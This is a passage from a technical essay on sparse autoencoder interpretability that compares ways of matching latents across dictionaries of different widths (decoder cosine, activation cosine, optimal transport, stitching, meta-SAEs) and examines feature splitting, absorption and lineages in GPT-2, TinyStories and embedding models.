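Suvorikova and colleagues prove with two small constructions that decoder cosine and activation cosine can disagree completely. In the first, two latents have the same direction, but one fires only when the underlying signal is at most 2 and the other only when it is larger. Their decoder cosine is 1 and their activation cosine is 0. In the second, two latents always fire together with equal strength but have perpendicular directions, so the values are reversed. The latents reconstruct the input perfectly in both cases, so a low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the scores agree.

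It is less clear how often this happens in trained SAEs. Leask and colleagues compared the two scores for latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, one score explained 87% of the variance in the other. This supports using decoder cosine, which takes less compute, as a substitute within that range. The result doesn't cover pairs below 0.5, where latents may fire together despite having different directions.

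Suvorikova and colleagues found a large disagreement in a much smaller setting. They trained five SAEs with 64 latents each on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model for simple stories, changing only the random seed. About 1% of latents had a partner in another SAE with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. When latents were matched by activation cosine with the same threshold, the share was 29% on stories about families and 31% on stories about animals.

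Part of this gap comes from how often the latents fire. Sixteen of the 64 are active on each token, so even unrelated latents have a fairly high activation cosine. Under one-to-one matching on the family stories, subtracting the averages lowers the mean activation score from 0.57 to 0.48, which is still above the mean decoder cosine of 0.41. An SAE this narrow is a poor guide to the GPT-2 dictionaries, but the result is a good reason to check both scores.

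Another option is to compare the latents' effects on the model's output. Causal similarity is the cosine between the two sets of output changes produced by removing each latent's contribution in turn. Suvorikova and colleagues show that when the output depends linearly on the activations, this equals the activation cosine multiplied by the cosine between the decoder directions after the rest of the model has transformed them. In that case, causal similarity can never exceed the activation cosine, and it can be negative even for nearly parallel decoder directions if the later layers respond only to the small difference between them.

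This score takes the most compute because every latent requires its own runs of the model. For SAEs with different seeds, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting the number of matched pairs that pass a test on the model's output alongside the number with a high decoder cosine. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that pass rises from layer 6 to layer 11, so the same decoder cosine may be better evidence in some layers than in others.

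Scores can also work together. Cao and colleagues require high activation coverage and a high value of what they call the reconstruction score:

$$S(p,c) = \min\left(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\right)$$

Here $d_c^*$ is the child concept's true direction, as estimated by training a linear classifier to distinguish the child's active tokens from all others. Both latents must point towards it. This condition removes the false parents that coverage accepts, but it requires training a classifier for every child. The score is still a cosine with the parent's direction, so the limit of $1/\tau^2$ perpendicular parents also applies.

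### Spreading a latent over several counterparts

Suvorikova and colleagues propose a method that doesn't have to decide pair by pair whether two latents match. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Each latent has a mass equal to its share of its dictionary's total energy. A transport plan $P$ says how much of each latent's mass goes to each latent in the other dictionary. If $a_p$ and $b_c$ are the masses of the latents in the two dictionaries, the plan must satisfy

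$$\sum_c P_{pc} = a_p, \qquad \sum_p P_{pc} = b_c$$

The transport cost between latents $p$ and $c$ is $2(1-\rho(p,c))$ per unit of mass, so mass tends to move between latents that fire in similar patterns. The method minimises the total cost plus a penalty, weighted by $\varepsilon$, that favours spreading each latent's mass across all latents in the other dictionary in proportion to their masses.

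The plan gives two fractions for each pair. $P_{pc}/a_p$ is the share of the parent's mass that goes to the child, and $P_{pc}/b_c$ is the share of the child's mass that comes from the parent. These can be very different. For example, two latents in the TinyStories SAEs respond to "mom", "dad" and "my". On family stories, the plan assigns 98.75% of the first latent's mass to the second, but this is only 54.76% of the second latent's mass.

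In the model of a split, the parent's mass goes to its children in proportion to their energy, so a three-way split stays visible however low the activation cosines are. This result is limited because the proof considers only one parent and its children. With only one possible source of mass, the transport plan would be the same even if the children were unrelated to the parent. In a full dictionary, the mass could also go to other latents, so the transport costs affect the plan.

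The plan for absorption is more informative. Suppose the first SAE has an "animal" latent and a "lion" latent, and both fire on lions. In the second SAE, the animal latent doesn't fire on lions, and the lion latent carries both contributions. If 20% of the first animal latent's energy falls on lions and $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, the plan sends 80% of that latent's mass to the second animal latent and 20% to the second lion latent. All of the first lion latent's mass goes to the second lion latent.

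The new lion latent therefore has two sources. If their contributions are perpendicular and equal in size on lions, each source provides half of the new latent's mass and has a decoder cosine of 0.707 with it. At a cutoff of 0.7, the new latent is a shared child of both. Its activation cosine is 1 with the original lion latent but $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ with the animal latent, so by that score its only parent is the original lion latent.

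The transport plan also handles the coloured shapes well. If all nine combinations are equally common and $\varepsilon$ is small, then by symmetry each combination gets half its mass from its colour and half from its shape, whereas activation cosine with a cutoff of 0.7 would have found no edges. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that when the splits are perfectly nested and $\varepsilon = 0$, combining the plan from a narrow to a middle SAE with the plan from the middle to a wide one gives exactly the direct narrow-to-wide plan. For small $\varepsilon$, the combined and direct plans differ slightly.

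These plans are hard to use as a test for a tree because the constraints on $P$ force every latent with any energy to receive its full mass from the other dictionary, so no latent is ever unmatched. The earthquake latents that appeared only in the wider dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet would still get parents, though dissimilar ones. One can count only the mass that moves between sufficiently similar latents, as Suvorikova and colleagues also do, but this brings back the bias against splits. A three-way split would again fail an activation cosine threshold of 0.7.

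The number of counterparts also depends on $\varepsilon$. Suvorikova and colleagues measure how widely the plan spreads each latent's mass as an effective number of counterparts, which is 3 if the mass divides equally among three latents. In the TinyStories SAEs, the average was 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and 24 at $\varepsilon = 0.30$, out of 64 latents. When an SAE is compared with itself, each latent's mass should stay on that latent, but only 69% of the mass did at $\varepsilon = 0.30$. In SAEs trained on the language model Pythia-160M, less than 30% stayed even at $\varepsilon = 0.10$. A latent with several counterparts in such a plan may have them only because of the penalty.

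Another choice is whether to weight latents by energy. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Suvorikova and colleagues trained, between 6 and 11 latents held about half of the energy, and they often fired on punctuation and function words. An energy-weighted fraction of shared children would mostly describe these few latents, but the question about trees concerns the thousands of others. Those others also matter when comparing dictionaries, since latents with only about 10% of the energy accounted for 28% to 40% of the transport cost across GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and a larger TinyStories model.

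Their main experiment compares SAEs of equal width with different seeds, so it does not test splitting across widths. It tests whether the SAEs differ more on some topics than on others. For the five TinyStories-1M SAEs, the average transport cost was 1.028 on animal stories and 1.054 on family stories. The difference was 0.026 (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.030) and appeared in all ten pairs of SAEs. About 64% of the difference came from changes in the latents' energies and 36% from changes in which latents fired together.

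The effect did not carry over to the three larger models. With ten seeds at a width of 3,072, each model's confidence interval included zero. For match graphs, the TinyStories result is mainly a warning that activation-based scores describe the SAEs on a particular body of text. How well transport plans recover parents and children across widths is untested outside the idealised models.

### Choosing what to report

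No single score or cutoff suits the whole test, so a study of feature splitting should report how many latents have zero, one, two and more parents over a range of cutoffs, for example from 0.3 to 0.8. Next to the counts for each cutoff, it should give the largest number of perpendicular parents a latent can have at that cutoff.

Changes in the number of parents per child as the cutoff falls help show whether the tree picture depends on the cutoff. A child with a cosine of 0.9 to one parent can have a cosine of at most 0.44 to any perpendicular parent, so it keeps a single parent at every cutoff from 0.45 to 0.9. An equal blend of three perpendicular parents goes from no parents to three as the cutoff drops below 0.577. If most children behave like the first, the tree picture does not depend on the cutoff. If many unmatched latents gain several parents at once, shared children were missed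 at the high cutoff. Some parents that appear at low cutoffs will be only loosely related to the child, which is one reason to use a second score.

The second score should come from activations, since another cosine between decoder directions would have the same limit on parents. Coverage or directed masked cosine works better here than plain activation cosine, which would remove many real splits. At each cutoff, the study can then count the edges that pass both scores, those that pass only on direction, and those that pass only on activation. The edges that pass both are the best candidates for real parent-child pairs. If a pair passes only on direction, the two latents may divide the same feature's inputs between them. If it passes only on activation, the parent may fire on nearly every input.

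## Splits, new latents and shared children in GPT-2 small

Leask and colleagues built match graphs for real dictionaries from decoder cosines, then checked them with a test that also depends on when latents fire. The work began as the July 2024 forum post by Bussmann and Leask, which gives the most detailed counts. The eight GPT-2 SAEs range in width from 768 to 98,304 latents, each twice as wide as the last. They all reconstruct the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to, at layer 8 of the model's 12. Each SAE was trained on 300 million tokens of web text with the same sparsity penalty, so width is the only intended difference.

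### Adding a latent to a narrower SAE

Leask and colleagues call their test SAE stitching. The simplest version adds one latent from the wider SAE to the narrower one, without retraining, and measures whether the reconstruction error rises or falls. The error should fall if the latent supplies something missing, and rise if it repeats what the narrower SAE already represents, because the reconstruction then includes the same content twice.

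Suppose the added latent $c$ has a decoder direction of length one, and let $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$ be what the narrower SAE fails to reconstruct. The new reconstruction is $\hat{x} + f_c(x)\,d_c$, so the mean squared error changes by

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[f_c(x)^2 - 2 f_c(x)\,\big(e(x)\cdot d_c\big)\Big]$$

This is negative only if the narrower SAE is missing, on average, more than half of what the latent would add along its direction. (Stitching also blends the two SAEs' decoder offsets, but these are nearly identical, with cosines of at least 0.997.)

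The formula may explain why a cosine of 0.7 works as a dividing line for GPT-2. If the narrower SAE has one relevant latent, with cosine $s$ to the new one, and that latent reproduces as much of the new latent's contribution as its direction allows, the change in error is the average of $f_c(x)^2\,(2s^2 - 1)$. This turns from negative to positive at $s = 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$. Bussmann and Leask found the dividing line experimentally by adding each of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest SAE to the 768-latent SAE, one at a time. Most latents lowered the error if their highest cosine with any latent in the 768-latent SAE was below about 0.7, and most raised it if that cosine was higher.

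| Effect of adding the latent | Highest cosine 0.7 or below | Highest cosine above 0.7 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error falls | 628 | 281 | 909 |
| Error rises | 29 | 598 | 627 |
| All | 657 | 879 | 1,536 |

Leask and colleagues call latents at or below the cutoff novel latents and those above it reconstruction latents. In the match graph, novel latents are unmatched and reconstruction latents are matched. The cosine and the error give the same classification for 1,226 latents, or 80%. This figure is slightly inflated because the cutoff came from the same data.

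The cutoff labels an equal blend of three perpendicular latents from the narrower SAE as new, because its cosine with each is too low. But if all three fire whenever the blend does, the narrower SAE already reconstructs it, and adding it should raise the error. Only 29 of the 657 unmatched latents raise the error (lower left), so few of them can be blends of this kind. For this pair of SAEs, the high cutoff doesn't seem to label many compositions as new latents.

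The larger disagreement involves 281 latents, nearly a third of the matched ones. For these, the narrower SAE has a latent pointing in a similar direction, but adding the wider SAE's latent still lowers the error. The most likely reason is that the supposed parent is inactive or weak on many of the child's inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues constructed an extreme case, with two latents that share a direction and never fire together. Measuring activation coverage would show how many of the 281 have such a parent, and those latents would fail the requirement that a child fire only where its parent does. If latents were classified as new by the error test alone, the new share would be 59% (909 of 1,536).

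### How much of the wider dictionary is new

The cosine cutoff leaves 657 of 1,536 latents (43%) unmatched. The summary at the top of the post instead puts novel latents at about 35% and similar ones at about 65%, without naming the pair of SAEs or explaining the difference from 43%. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, which shares two authors with the GPT-2 study, repeats the lower figure as "one-third" for a doubling of width. The published counts support 43% for the step from 768 to 1,536.

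Another experiment in the post gives a rough check at larger widths. Bussmann and Leask built what they call a Frankenstein SAE. They started with the 768-latent dictionary, went through the wider ones in order, and added every latent whose cosine similarity with everything collected so far was below 0.7. After the 49,152-latent SAE, the collection held about 40,200 latents. The six wider SAEs have 96,768 latents in total, so about 41% of these had no match in the collection when they were checked. The widest SAE has half of the 96,768 latents, so it heavily influences this average. Still, new latents evidently keep appearing after the first doubling.

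Some latents would go unmatched even without a change in width, because two training runs never give identical dictionaries. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of equal width and found that 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. The remaining 6% or so is far below 43%, so most of the new latents in GPT-2 come with the added width. This baseline holds only for these SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that different seeds shared only 30% of latents in an SAE with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

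The equal-width result also allows a rough estimate of how much splitting there is. Suppose nearly all of the 768 narrow latents have their own close counterpart in the 1,536-latent SAE, as they do in another 768-latent SAE. These counterparts would account for 720 to 768 of the 879 matched latents, leaving 110 to 160 as extra children from splits. The first doubling would then add four to six times as many latents for new content as for splitting old latents. Direct counts of children per parent would be more reliable.

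One of the new latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the 768-latent SAE are a latent for "suggest", "note" and "report" (cosine 0.35), one for "surely" and "no doubt" (0.30), and one for "protect" and "security" (0.30). Even if these three were perpendicular and all fired on "make sure", they would account for only about 30% of the latent's squared length, and the reconstruction error shows the same gap.

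| SAE | Error where the "make sure" latent is inactive | Error where it is active | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

Both SAEs do worse on inputs with "make sure", but the extra error is twice as large in the SAE without the latent. The average over all 657 unmatched latents follows a similar pattern. The comparison with the wider SAE is needed because some inputs are harder to reconstruct in general, as the first row shows.

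Splits appear in the same series. In a reply under the post, one of its authors describes a weekday latent at width 768 that splits into separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on at width 49,152. The original latent points close to the average of the single-day latents. A reader had asked whether the children of a split are alternatives, only one of which applies at a time, or whether they usually fire in mixtures, like red, green and blue in a colour. Alternatives would form a classification of the kind a tree describes, while children that fire in mixtures would span a small space of possible values. The single-day latents behave like alternatives, since each fires on only one day, but other latents fire on several days. A match graph made from decoder directions doesn't show whether children are alternatives or fire in mixtures.

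Leask and colleagues repeated the stitching test on two SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Both come from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models. Added latents switched from helping to hurting at a cosine of about 0.4, so they moved the cutoff there. One possible reason is that the narrower Gemma SAE spreads the content of a wide latent over several of its own. If $k$ perpendicular latents each have cosine $s$ with the wide latent, the switch comes where $ks^2 = 1/2$, which requires about three latents at $s = 0.4$. If so, many children in Gemma have several parents. But Leask and colleagues didn't test this explanation or report an unmatched share for the Gemma pair to compare with the 43%.

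*Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), a workshop version of the study, describes the same two kinds of latent in a third model, Pythia-410M. The forum post mentions "similar results" for that model from SAEs with 8,192 and 16,384 latents, but gives no counts.

### Groups of latents and shared children

Most matched latents raise the error when added to a narrower SAE, so they have to replace latents already in it. To find out which ones, Leask and colleagues use the match graph of the two SAEs, a bipartite graph whose edges only join latents from different SAEs. A connected group contains all the latents that can be reached from one another along these edges. Stitching replaces a group's latents from the narrower SAE with its latents from the wider one.

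The swap has to involve the whole group because some parents share children. Inserting "blue square" makes both "blue" and "square" partly redundant, but removing those two leaves blue circles and red squares uncovered, so the latents for those have to be inserted too. This is why the coloured shapes form a single group of 15 latents. If every child has at most one parent, each group with any edges contains exactly one narrow latent, so counting the groups with two or more narrow latents would directly test the tree picture.

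Leask and colleagues report neither the number of shared children nor the distribution of group sizes. They state that some wide latents have a high cosine similarity with several narrow ones, and they draw a few connected groups from the 768 and 1,536 pair as examples. Their results show that shared children exist at a cutoff of 0.7, but not whether they make up 1% of matched latents or 30%. The number would be easy to compute, since the SAEs are public.

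The swaps give some indirect evidence about the shape of the graph. Adding the unmatched latents first and then swapping groups one at a time changes the dictionary gradually from width 768 to 12,288. Each swap has a smaller effect at larger widths because the change is spread over more swaps. This gradual change would be impossible if shared children tied most of the latents into one giant group, because a single swap would then replace most of the dictionary. The graph at a cutoff of 0.7 must therefore consist of many separate groups. It is less clear how much of this separation comes from the dictionaries and how much from the cutoff, which allows a latent at most two perpendicular parents.

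The average number of active latents per token (L0) is more suggestive. Adding the 657 unmatched latents to the 768-latent SAE raises its L0 from 35.2 to 53.1, so they contribute about 18 active latents per token. The full 1,536-latent SAE has an L0 of 39.5, which leaves about 22 for its 879 matched latents. These latents serve roughly the same function as the 768 in the narrower SAE, but with about 22 active at a time instead of 35.

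Clean splitting can't produce the drop in L0, because it replaces one active parent with one active child. Composition can, because one "blue square" latent replaces two others. Absorption can too, because the general latent stops firing where a specific one fires. The drop may also occur because a narrow SAE without a "make sure" latent uses weak activations of "suggest" and "surely" as a substitute, which become unnecessary once the proper latent exists. The drop therefore shows that clean splitting isn't the only change, but not how much of the rest is composition.

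Adding all the unmatched latents lowers the narrower SAE's error by almost 10%, while the full step to 1,536 latents lowers it by 18%. About half of the improvement therefore comes from these new latents and the rest from replacements, even though most replacements raise the error when made alone.

### Decomposing the decoder directions

If wide latents are compositions, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues do this with a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a language model's activations. It approximates each decoder direction $d_i$ as a sum of a few directions from a second, smaller dictionary:

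$$d_i \approx c' + \sum_j g_j(d_i)\, m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$, $g_j(d_i)$ is its activation on latent $i$, and $c'$ is an offset. A meta-latent fires on latents the way an ordinary latent fires on tokens.

They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. An average of four meta-latents are active on each direction, so the average meta-latent is active on about 85 directions. The meta-SAE has too few meta-latents to memorise the dictionary, so it has to learn parts that many latents share.

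The best-known decomposition is of a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. Its meta-latents concern science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby has meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R. A latent for the Android operating system has meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. These meta-latents mix meaning, spelling and association, so they don't resemble the levels of a taxonomy.

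To test the decompositions on a larger sample, the authors had GPT-4o-mini write a description of each latent and meta-latent. They then showed it the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked which of five latents these belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When the authors replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction got only slightly worse. This matters for the match graph because it links the parts of a wide latent to actual latents in a narrower SAE.

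### How far composition explains shared children

The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions, so they share a lot of structure. By chance, the best four of 2,304 random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream would explain only about 5% of another random direction.

A tree could give the same percentage, so this figure doesn't show whether the latents share structure in the way composition requires. One meta-latent with a cosine of 0.74 to a latent explains 55% of its squared length, and so do four perpendicular meta-latents together, each with a cosine of 0.37. The first case looks like a child with one parent and the second like a composition. The average of four active meta-latents per latent doesn't distinguish these cases, because the type of SAE used here (BatchTopK) fixes that average in advance. Latents in a perfect tree would also average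 four meta-latents, some of which could be successive ancestors on one branch, such as "science" and then "physics".

The five-way test also doesn't help much here. The four wrong answers are random latents from the whole dictionary, so one accurate meta-latent is often enough to identify the right answer. "Science" alone would usually distinguish the Einstein latent from latents for, say, commas and rugby. The result supports the claim that the meta-latents are relevant, but a dictionary in which every latent had one broad parent could also pass the test.

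The examples are better evidence than the averages. Some German things have nothing to do with science and some scientists aren't German, so neither category contains the other, and a tree can't place the Einstein latent under both. The same is true of rugby and the letter R. So at least some wide latents combine parts that a tree would have to keep separate. But these examples were selected, and the paper gives no estimate of how many of the 49,152 latents are like them.

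The remaining 45% of variance also limits the explanation. In the coloured-shape example, "blue" and "square" completely reproduce "blue square". But many people are famous German scientists, so something in the Einstein latent has to distinguish him from Max Planck, and part of the remaining variance may be what does so. The rest may come from the small number of meta-latents or from imprecise training. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, accepts that the Einstein latent mixes several concepts and adds that it may still be a good use of a place in the dictionary.

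A more direct check would take the shared children from the match graph and ask how well their own parents reproduce them. If a child has cosine $s$ with each of two parents, and the parents have cosine $r$ with each other, the best combination of the two explains a share

$$R^2 = \frac{2s^2}{1+r}$$

of the child's squared length. At $s = 0.7$, this is 98% for perpendicular parents and 65% for parents with a cosine of 0.5. A high value would be good evidence that the child is a composition of those two latents. Leask and colleagues don't report it. Their case rests on two findings from different places, shared children between widths 768 and 1,536 and decomposable latents at width 49,152.

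### Later tests of the composition account

Leask and colleagues attribute composition to the sparsity penalty. If they are right, training with a different objective should give latents that are harder to decompose, and two later studies partly support this. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the decoder variance for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs and 42% for Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the input without the later latents. Some of the shared structure therefore depends on how the SAE was trained, but most of it remains under the Matryoshka objective.

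Levinson trained a meta-SAE together with an ordinary SAE on GPT-2 large, and penalised the ordinary SAE when its decoder directions were easy for the meta-SAE to reconstruct. With the best settings, the average correlation between the firing of two latents fell by 7.5%. The latents were also slightly easier for a language model to describe, with a mean score of 0.248 instead of 0.230, though only 51.6% of them scored higher than their counterparts. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

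With a penalty about three times as strong, error rose by 13% to 20% and latents fired together more often than without any penalty. Levinson thinks some of the shared geometry reflects real structure in the data, which the strong penalty damages. In his examples, broad latents also become narrower, which is unexpected under the composition account. A latent for the word "too" splits into one for excess ("too hot") and one for addition ("me too"), and a latent for "let" splits into three uses. None of the examples shows an Einstein-like latent breaking up into "scientist" and "German". The size of the meta-dictionary may also matter here, and he didn't vary it.

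Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) present the strongest challenge in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They argue that narrow SAEs contain the mixtures and wide SAEs separate them. In their theory, a language model's representations are sums of atomic features from a fixed set, and wider SAEs recover more of these features, starting with the most common. A narrow SAE with too few latents may merge atomic features that often occur together into one "molecule". One of their 4,096-latent SAEs has a latent that fires on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Their widest SAE, with 131,072 latents, has separate latents for these.

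Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the decoder directions at width 4,096 had a one-to-one match above 0.7 in every wider SAE they trained. This is compatible with 43% of latents being new, because the 70% is a share of the narrow SAE's latents and the 43% is a share of the wide SAE's. Even if all 4,096 persisted, they would match only 3% of the latents in the widest SAE. The theory also predicts many new latents, because wider SAEs reach rarer atoms.

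However, a shared child can be simpler than both of its parents. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are perpendicular atoms, and a narrow SAE has one latent that combines $a$ and $b$ equally and another that combines $a$ and $c$ equally. If a wider SAE has a latent for $a$ alone, its cosine with each narrow latent is 0.707, so it counts as a shared child at a cutoff of 0.7.

The formula for $R^2$ can distinguish this case from composition. The two narrow latents have a cosine of 0.5 because they share $a$, and together they explain only two thirds of the child. In composition, "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and together explain all of "blue square". Real parents will rarely match either pattern this closely, but checking every shared child in the GPT-2 series would show which account fits more of them.

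## Following latents through several widths

Each match graph for GPT-2 joins only two dictionaries, but the tree picture describes splitting across several, such as base64 going from one latent to three and then to many. Tracing a latent's lineage means starting from that latent in a narrow SAE, finding its children in the next SAE, then their children in the one after that, and so on. This requires no new scores, but small errors in individual matches can build up along the chain.

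### How errors build up

Some latents drop out at each step by chance, as they do between SAEs of equal width. If each step lost 10% of latents independently, a chain of five steps would keep only 59%. Figures from Peng and colleagues help to check whether losses are independent. Besides counting the latents that persist in every wider SAE, they retrained three of the SAEs with a different seed. These are the results for Google's Gemini Embedding 2:

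| Width | Matched at the same width with another seed | Number of wider SAEs | Matched in all wider SAEs if losses were independent | Matched in all wider SAEs, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 8 | 50% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 5 | 50% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 2 | 30% | 48.5% |

The independent estimate assumes that each wider SAE loses as many latents as a change of seed does. The observed shares are all higher, so the same latents tend to go unmatched repeatedly, and more latents should stay matched through long chains than simple multiplication predicts. But almost half of the latents at width 32,768 have no match even in another SAE of the same width, so many lineages would break there for reasons other than width.

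Similarity can also shrink along a chain without any matching error. In the split model of Suvorikova and colleagues, the child's share of the parent's energy determines their activation cosine, and these shares multiply from step to step. If every latent splits into two equal children, a latent has a cosine of 0.71 with its children, 0.50 with its grandchildren, and 0.18 with its descendants five steps away. At a cutoff of 0.7, stepwise matching therefore finds all the descendants, while direct matching to the original latent finds only its children.

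Activation coverage doesn't shrink in this way, but it has a different weakness. Let $g$ be a latent, $m$ its child and $c$ its grandchild, and let $n_m$ and $n_c$ be the numbers of inputs on which $m$ and $c$ are active. Then

$$\mathrm{cov}(g,c) \;\ge\; \mathrm{cov}(m,c) - \big(1-\mathrm{cov}(g,m)\big)\,\frac{n_m}{n_c}$$

If coverage is perfect at both steps, $g$ also covers $c$ perfectly. But if $g$ misses 5% of $m$'s inputs and $c$ fires on 5% of $m$'s inputs, the bound is zero, because $g$ may miss every input on which $c$ fires.

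A wrong match near the start of a chain causes the most errors because all its descendants are misplaced too. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, which trains SAEs on embeddings of astrophysics abstracts, nearest-neighbour matching links a latent for luminous blue variables, a type of star, to a wider SAE's latents for Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi models and Lyman break galaxies. The three topics are unrelated and were probably linked because their abbreviations (LBV, LTB and LBG) look alike. In a still wider SAE, every descendant of the two wrong matches would count as a descendant of the star latent.

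### The TinyStories lineages

The best-documented lineages come from Noa Nabeshima, who co-wrote *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The model is a four-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. Several places in the model, including the residual stream, each have a series of SAEs with 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents.

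To find a latent's children, the method computes the latent's directed masked cosine with every latent in the next SAE, scales it by the ratio of the candidate's largest activation to the parent's, and keeps the pairs that score above 0.6. It then repeats the search from each child. Masked cosine works better here than plain activation cosine because it stays at 1 throughout a chain of clean splits.

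However, the cutoff is permissive. If both latents always fire with the same strength, and the parent is active on a share $q$ of the child's inputs, their masked cosine is $\sqrt{q}$. A score of 0.6 then requires the parent to be active on only 36% of the child's inputs, or 9% if the child's largest activation is twice the parent's.

The result is often a DAG, because some latents have several parents in the previous SAE. The paper doesn't report how often. To simplify the interactive display, Nabeshima places each of these latents only under its highest-scoring parent and acknowledges that this hides some of the structure. This simplification hides more in a lineage than in a comparison of two SAEs, because dropping one edge can remove a whole branch from another parent's descendants.

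Even before any pruning, a downward search from one latent also misses any parent that doesn't descend from that latent. In the coloured-shapes example, a search from "blue" finds three coloured shapes but never reaches "square", so it returns a tree. The DAGs in the TinyStories searches must therefore come from children shared by two descendants of the same starting latent. The full match graph would contain at least as many shared children, and probably more.

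### The "female words" lineage

The best-known TinyStories lineage starts from a latent at width 300 that fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. It has a near copy at width 1,000, but the copy often doesn't fire on the names Lily and Sue. In this example of absorption, two other latents at that width fire on those names, one on Sue and the other on Lily and a few similar names, such as Luna.

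At greater widths, many latents for particular names and words replace the general latent. Nabeshima compared the 300-latent SAE with an ordinary SAE of 25,000 latents, of which about 30 are active on each token. In the wider SAE, the closest match to the "female words" latent fires only on variants of "she". Someone who had only the wider SAE could easily miss that the model treats Lily as a female name, although the decoder direction of the Lily latent probably still contains that information.

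Nabeshima picked these latents by hand to illustrate absorption, so they don't show how common the pattern is. But they show that a latent can seem to persist from one width to the next even though what it responds to has changed. A label copied from a latent at width 300 to its counterpart at width 1,000 would be wrong for two of the most common names in the stories.

### Parents that survive and parents that disappear

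A tree can include the near copy as one more child of the original latent. If the near copy never fired on Lily or Sue, the three children at width 1,000 would divide the original's inputs between them, as in a standard split. The tree would be accurate, but the near copy would need an odd label, "female words except Lily and Sue".

A parent that still fires on all its earlier inputs at the next width is harder to place. Suppose the general latent's copy at width 1,000 did fire on Lily. A Lily latent at width 3,000 would then have two parents, the earlier Lily latent and the general one, and would count as a shared child. This differs from "blue square" because one parent's inputs lie inside the other's. The general latent is more like a grandparent that is still present at width 1,000. Absorption prevents this double match by stopping the general latent from firing on Lily, so it can make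 a match graph look more like a tree.

Some parent latents stay intact in ordinary SAEs. In the astrophysics SAEs, all three widths have a general latent for periodicity, and the widest also has one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars, a kind of active galaxy. A count of shared children should therefore separate those with nested parents from those whose parents merely overlap, because only overlapping parents are evidence against a hierarchy in which everything has one place.

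Peng and colleagues do this within a single dictionary. They look for pairs in their 131,072-latent Gemini SAE in which the parent fires on at least about 70% of the child's inputs and the child fires on at most half of the parent's. The parent must also fire at least five times as often on the child's inputs as it does overall, which excludes latents that fire nearly everywhere. When a food latent covers both "cheese" and "cheddar", and "cheese" covers "cheddar", they remove the direct link from food to cheddar. This reduces 154,316 links to 114,762, so about a quarter of the original links were shortcuts past an intermediate latent. Counting them as extra parents would have made the structure look less like a tree than it is.

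A latent can still have several parents after this step, but Peng and colleagues don't report how many do. Their diagram for food is a tree of 33 selected latents with 32 links, so every latent except the root has one parent. It includes latents for fast food, nutritional information, and calorie questions about fast-food chains. The calorie latent seems to belong under both of the others.

The tree can also remain intact when a parent disappears. The name latents still have an ancestor at width 300, even though the general concept is absent from the later layers. The difficulty arises when a parent disappears and then returns, which Peng and colleagues found with words that start with "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the most general "a" latent fires.

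| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fire on most of those words in place of the general latent. At 131,072, the general latent reappears and fires alongside the specific ones. Matching latents from each of these widths to the next with a strict coverage cutoff could make the general latent at 131,072 appear to have no parent, even though it is nearly the same as the one at 512. Matching the 512 and 131,072 SAEs directly would find the connection.

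Matching by decoder direction would also link the general latents across the gap, since those at 512 and 2,048 both have a cosine of roughly 0.9 with the one that reappears. But it would miss the relation between the general latent and its specific ones. The "ab" latent at 131,072 has a cosine of only about 0.08 with the general latent at 512, although the general latent fires on at least 94% of the "ab" words where the specific one is active. Because the general latent now fires too, the specific latent's decoder doesn't have to include the general direction. A high cutoff on decoder cosine is therefore better at finding children that have replaced a parent than children that exist alongside one.

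The dip at middle widths disappeared when Peng and colleagues let more latents fire per input in the narrower SAEs. So a broken lineage may reflect the sparsity setting rather than width.

### Training several widths together

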